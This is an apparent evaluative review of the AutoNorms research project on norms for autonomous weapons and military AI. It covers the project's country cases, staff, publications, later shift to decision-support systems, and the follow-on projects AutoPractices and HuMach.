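The project's best evidence that existing practice can become a standard comes from the United States. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and in a 2018 working paper the United States called this "a flexible term" with no fixed level. Bode and colleagues report that American delegates have publicly presented two existing air defence systems, Phalanx and Aegis, as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. The USS Vincennes was equipped with Aegis when it shot down the Iranian airliner.

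According to the progress report in CORDIS, the American position also draws on stories from popular culture, including some about helpful machines. In *Terminator 2*, a robot protects its human companions, obeys their orders and uses force with superhuman precision. American delegates have similarly argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate, spare civilians and help weapons carry out their commanders' intentions. But officials could have arrived at these arguments from engineering studies or from a wish to keep their options open. To show that the films influenced them, one would need evidence of how the delegates wrote their statements.

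American policy has also changed more than Russian policy. In the early talks, the United States was fairly willing to discuss the problems autonomous weapons might cause, but it came to stress their benefits as the Pentagon looked to AI and robotics to keep its lead over China and Russia. Bode told Ruigrok that the Biden administration was more open to non-binding principles, and that the country has since turned back towards deregulation.

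### What the choice of countries allows

The choice of influential weapons developers suited the question of how such countries shape norms. It also allowed a useful comparison, because China, Russia and the United States take very different public positions on a ban but are all developing weapons that need less human intervention. Public positions are evidently a poor guide to what states are building, which supports Bode's decision to study practices as well as diplomacy.

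The research design required a country that could build these weapons but had decided not to. If a reduced human role seemed normal even there, the evidence for an international norm would be much stronger. Japan came closest because it had an advanced robotics industry and had declared no interest in fully autonomous weapons. Of the original four countries, the team studied Japan least.

States that buy weapons are also missing. Far more countries operate air defence systems than build them, and a developer's practices become an international norm only if officers in other countries accept them too. Those officers may adopt the manufacturer's training and assumptions along with the equipment, or they may impose stricter rules of their own, but the project's cases can't show which.

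India was a substitute, but it proved a valuable addition to the study. It chaired the meetings of government experts in Geneva in 2017 and 2018, and its defence ministry published a catalogue of 75 AI-based products in 2022. India opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, although the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries to which it belongs, supports them. In 2021 India told the experts that autonomy would make weapons more accurate and avoid human error. Bode and Mohan's chapter shows that a country of the Global South can make much the same arguments as the United States.

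The six countries include none of the states that have pressed hardest for a treaty, although the team came to attach great importance to those states. In their 2023 comparison, Bode and colleagues argued that such states could negotiate outside the consensus rule, through a vote in the UN General Assembly or in a separate forum like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. They thought a treaty could stigmatise autonomous weapons even if China, Russia and the United States stayed out, and cited the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined. If they are right, a country can influence norms without a large AI budget, and Austria, Brazil or Mexico would have been worth studying alongside the developers.

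## Who did the work and how the project ended

The project covered countries unevenly largely because of who worked on it. In July 2020 Bode planned for four permanent members and an advisory board with theoretical and country knowledge, whose members she did not name. Five researchers worked with her at different times. One specialised in Russia, two in China and one in the United States, but none in Japan. Bode had a partner in Japan, the Centre for the Promotion of Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, though it is unclear what the centre contributed.

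### The five researchers

Hendrik Huelss had worked with Bode at Kent. His Center for War Studies profile, *Hendrik Huelss*, lists him as a senior researcher on AutoNorms from August 2020 to July 2023. He worked largely on theory and wrote the project's 2022 book with Bode. In a later University of Southern Denmark profile, he describes himself as an associate professor and an affiliated senior researcher on AutoNorms until 2025, so the university had probably taken over his salary.

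Anna Nadibaidze studied Russia. The ERC funded her doctoral project, which ran from March 2021 to February 2024, according to the Center for War Studies page *Anna Nadibaidze*. She published "Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems" in 2022. Apart from the team's three-country comparison, the CORDIS publication list has six titles that name Russia, all of which she wrote or co-wrote. She is now a postdoctoral researcher on HuMach, a later project of Bode's. The Balsillie School's page *Anna Nadibaidze* also lists a visiting post at the Canadian school from September to November 2026, to research the risks of AI in military targeting.

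Tom Watts covered the United States. He and Bode wrote "Machine guardians" (2023), on the Terminator films and American arguments about autonomous weapons. He worked for AutoNorms until October 2022, according to Royal Holloway's *Tom Watts gives a lecture on the past present and future* (2022). He then took up a three-year Leverhulme fellowship at Royal Holloway, University of London, to study American foreign policy and remote warfare. He left two months before the opinion survey began, but Bode and colleagues included him as an author when they published the results in December 2024.

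Guangyu Qiao-Franco was the first of the two China specialists. Her main contribution was the 2023 article she wrote with Bode on Chinese ideas about how people and machines should interact. She also co-wrote a study of AI weapons in military video games. She was on the team by October 2022, when she helped host a guest lecturer. According to Radboud University's *Dr G. Qiao-Franco (Guangyu)*, she is now an assistant professor there, in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and an honorary senior researcher on AutoNorms.

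In February 2023 the University of Southern Denmark advertised for a researcher to cover China. The advertisement, *Postdoctoral fellow in the ERC Starting project AUTONORMS*, offered a full-time post for 18 months from 1 August 2023. Applicants needed a doctorate in international relations or a related area of political science, and had to be proficient or nearly so in English and Mandarin. Knowledge of AI or autonomous weapons and experience of interviewing experts were "desirable" but not required. The researcher would study Chinese practices in the military, dual-use and popular imagination contexts, and publish at least two peer-reviewed articles and two blog posts.

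Eighteen months was a short time to gather evidence about a secretive military and get two articles through peer review. The low priority given to interviewing suggests that Bode expected to rely mainly on written Chinese sources. These can reveal a great deal about policy debates, but are less likely to show whether officers see a reduced human role as right or merely as routine.

Qiaochu Zhang probably got the job. The European University Institute's (EUI) *Max Weber Fellow* page describes her as an AutoNorms postdoctoral researcher with a focus on China, who completed her doctorate at Manchester in 2024. Since the university wanted someone who already had a doctorate, she may have started later than August 2023. A later start would also explain why she was still on the team in April 2025, after a contract on the advertised dates would have ended. She wrote "Ensuring the exercise of human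 agency in AI-based military systems" (2025) with Bode, Nadibaidze and Watts. She went on to a fellowship at the EUI in Florence.

### Output by January 2025

The team's third progress report to the EU covers the period to 31 January 2025 and is available on CORDIS. It lists the number of publications under each project objective.

| Type of publication | How practices make norms | Country analysis | Total |
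|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Books | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chapters in edited volumes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Opinion essays | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Policy reports | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy briefs | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This is a lot for a small team, although some of the publications overlap. The separate publication list in CORDIS has 21 journal articles, excluding a repeated entry, and one appears to be a German version of another. Bode wrote or co-wrote 13. Huelss, Nadibaidze and Qiao-Franco wrote the other eight without her, some with colleagues from outside the project.

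The team still promised "additional fine-grained analysis" of six countries and the evaluation of effects on the security order. Judging by their titles, none of the publications that team members list from 2025 and 2026 is that evaluation.

### From weapons to decision support systems

By then the team had widened its research beyond autonomous weapons. In 2024 Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang published a review of AI decision support systems, which help people decide on the use of force, for example by searching surveillance data for patterns, predicting what an enemy will do or proposing a target. A person still decides whether to attack, so these systems are not autonomous weapons.

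AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, sent to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025, explains the change. The team wrote that over the previous two or three years, the international debate had moved beyond weapons to the many other tasks for which armed forces use AI, especially in targeting. Diplomats had also begun to pay more attention to how people and machines work together. Another reason for the submission's focus was that the General Assembly had asked for views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

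The team argued that a person with the final say may still have little influence on a decision. To exercise what it called human agency, people have to understand what a system does in the situation at hand, have time to weigh the options, and act in a way that leaves someone responsible. They may trust the software even when they know it can fail, especially under pressure to act quickly, a tendency called automation bias. A system that recommends a course of action also narrows the choices they consider. When several systems feed into one another, a person may approve individual outputs without much control over the result.

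The team wrote that the software is comparable to an autonomous system if the human role shrinks to ticking boxes. It complained that the Geneva talks dealt only with the "tail-end" of targeting, when a weapon is about to strike, although mistakes can build up long before that. It wanted the General Assembly's disarmament committee to concentrate on decision support systems. It also asked states to record problematic practices as well as good ones, and to involve companies, academics and civil society in writing operational standards.

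The argument is a natural extension of the air defence study. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a target faces much the same difficulty whether the proposal comes from a missile battery or from a program that analyses intelligence. But the submission has thinner evidence. It discusses no particular system or attack, cites only work by members of the team, and has nothing like the official inquiries into the Patriot shootings to draw on.

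The change kept the project current. Bode told Ruigrok that in 2020 the subject still had "a bit of a science-fiction element", and that armed forces had since made much more use of such systems. The change also added a new subject while the work on Japan and the security order remained unfinished.

### When the grant ended

The funded research most likely ended on 31 July 2025, as planned, but the University of Southern Denmark's records conflict. Bode's and Nadibaidze's staff pages give July 2025, while the university's research portal lists the project as finished but dates it from 1 August 2020 to 31 July 2026.

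The portal entry contains at least one obvious mistake, because it describes a different project, on how China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea use educational opportunities to win influence among the indigenous peoples of the Arctic. Huelss's profile on the same portal also gives the 2026 date, but it probably draws on the same database. In his own text, he dates the project from 2020 to 2025.

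Still, the later date may be correct. It falls exactly a year after the planned end, which would fit a one-year extension from the ERC. A fourth reporting period as long as the third would also have ended on 31 July 2026.

Nadibaidze began her post on HuMach in August 2025, which supports the earlier end date for the research itself. An extension could have kept the grant formally open for another year after most of the team had moved to other work.

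Bode and Huelss published a handbook chapter on AI and the production of knowledge in international relations in December 2025, and the ERC published Ruigrok's account of the project in April 2026. Bode explained in that account how the team had got round some of the secrecy. Its members attended UN meetings as observers and talked informally with diplomats, who came to trust them. That trust led to invitations to closed meetings, where officials and company representatives spoke more freely. The team could check its reading of public documents against these conversations, which outsiders cannot verify.

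Bode also told Ruigrok that she feared a "slippery slope" in which people who accept less human control in war may come to accept it in policing, welfare and employment. AutoNorms did not study those fields, so this is not one of its findings.

### AutoPractices and HuMach

Two further projects under Bode began before AutoNorms ended. Each had its own money and a different purpose.

| Project | Funding | Dates | Purpose |
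|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNorms | ERC Starting Grant | August 2020 to July 2025 | Explain how practices change norms on the use of force |
| AutoPractices | ERC Proof of Concept grant | June 2024 to December 2025 | Turn the findings into practical guidance |
| HuMach | Independent Research Fund Denmark | August 2024 to July 2028 | Study how people and machines share decisions in war |

AutoPractices started from the idea that if practices can weaken human control, better ones can strengthen it. CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies* describes a plan to map what people who make and use these systems already do, agree on best practices with them at three workshops, and distribute the results as a toolkit. The Center for War Studies' *AutoPractices* (2024) names three outside partners: Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute;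 Shimona Mohan, who worked at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research but took part in a personal capacity; and Ariel Conn. Conn was an expert member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a Dutch-financed body on which Bode also served.

The project produced a *Map of Practices* in September 2025 and two journal articles that December, according to the University of Southern Denmark. The Center for War Studies (2026) published the toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, on 12 January, twelve days after the project ended. It is meant for policymakers, developers and users of military AI.

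Bode presented two of the toolkit's practices at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026. In her speaking notes, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026), she recommended regular communication between the people who use a system and those who worked on it at earlier stages. Users should also be able to check the system's output against other sources and challenge it. The second practice was consistent record-keeping, so that knowledge and concerns about a system pass along the chain of command. Both are meant to prevent "nominal" human control, in which people appear to perform an important function but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do it.

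This is sensible advice even for readers who doubt that reduced human control has become an international norm. It is harder to follow when an operator has ten seconds, which is too little time to consult another source. For fast weapons, communication between users and designers probably matters more, because designers can act on what crews report before the next version enters service. Bode acknowledged that the practice depends on an organisation being open to feedback. The US Army is a discouraging example, because it knew before the Patriot shootings that the software misclassified aircraft but did not warn its operators.

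HuMach, short for "Human-Machine Interaction", is another research project. *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode* (Jørgensen 2023) reported that the Danish fund awarded it DKK 5.8 million, about €780,000 or roughly half the AutoNorms grant. AutoNorms studied what states come to regard as acceptable, whereas HuMach studies how much room soldiers working with a machine have to question its output, which Bode calls "deliberative space".

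AutoNorms set out to compare rival powers, while HuMach examines the "Responsible AI" agenda of some Western states. The Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) lists partners at Northeastern University, Georgetown University, the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst and the Stockholm institute. It gives 1 August 2024 as the starting date, but Bode's and Nadibaidze's staff pages give August 2025, which may be when the main research began. In April 2026 Bode and Nadibaidze organised a conference on changing human-machine interactions in warfare.
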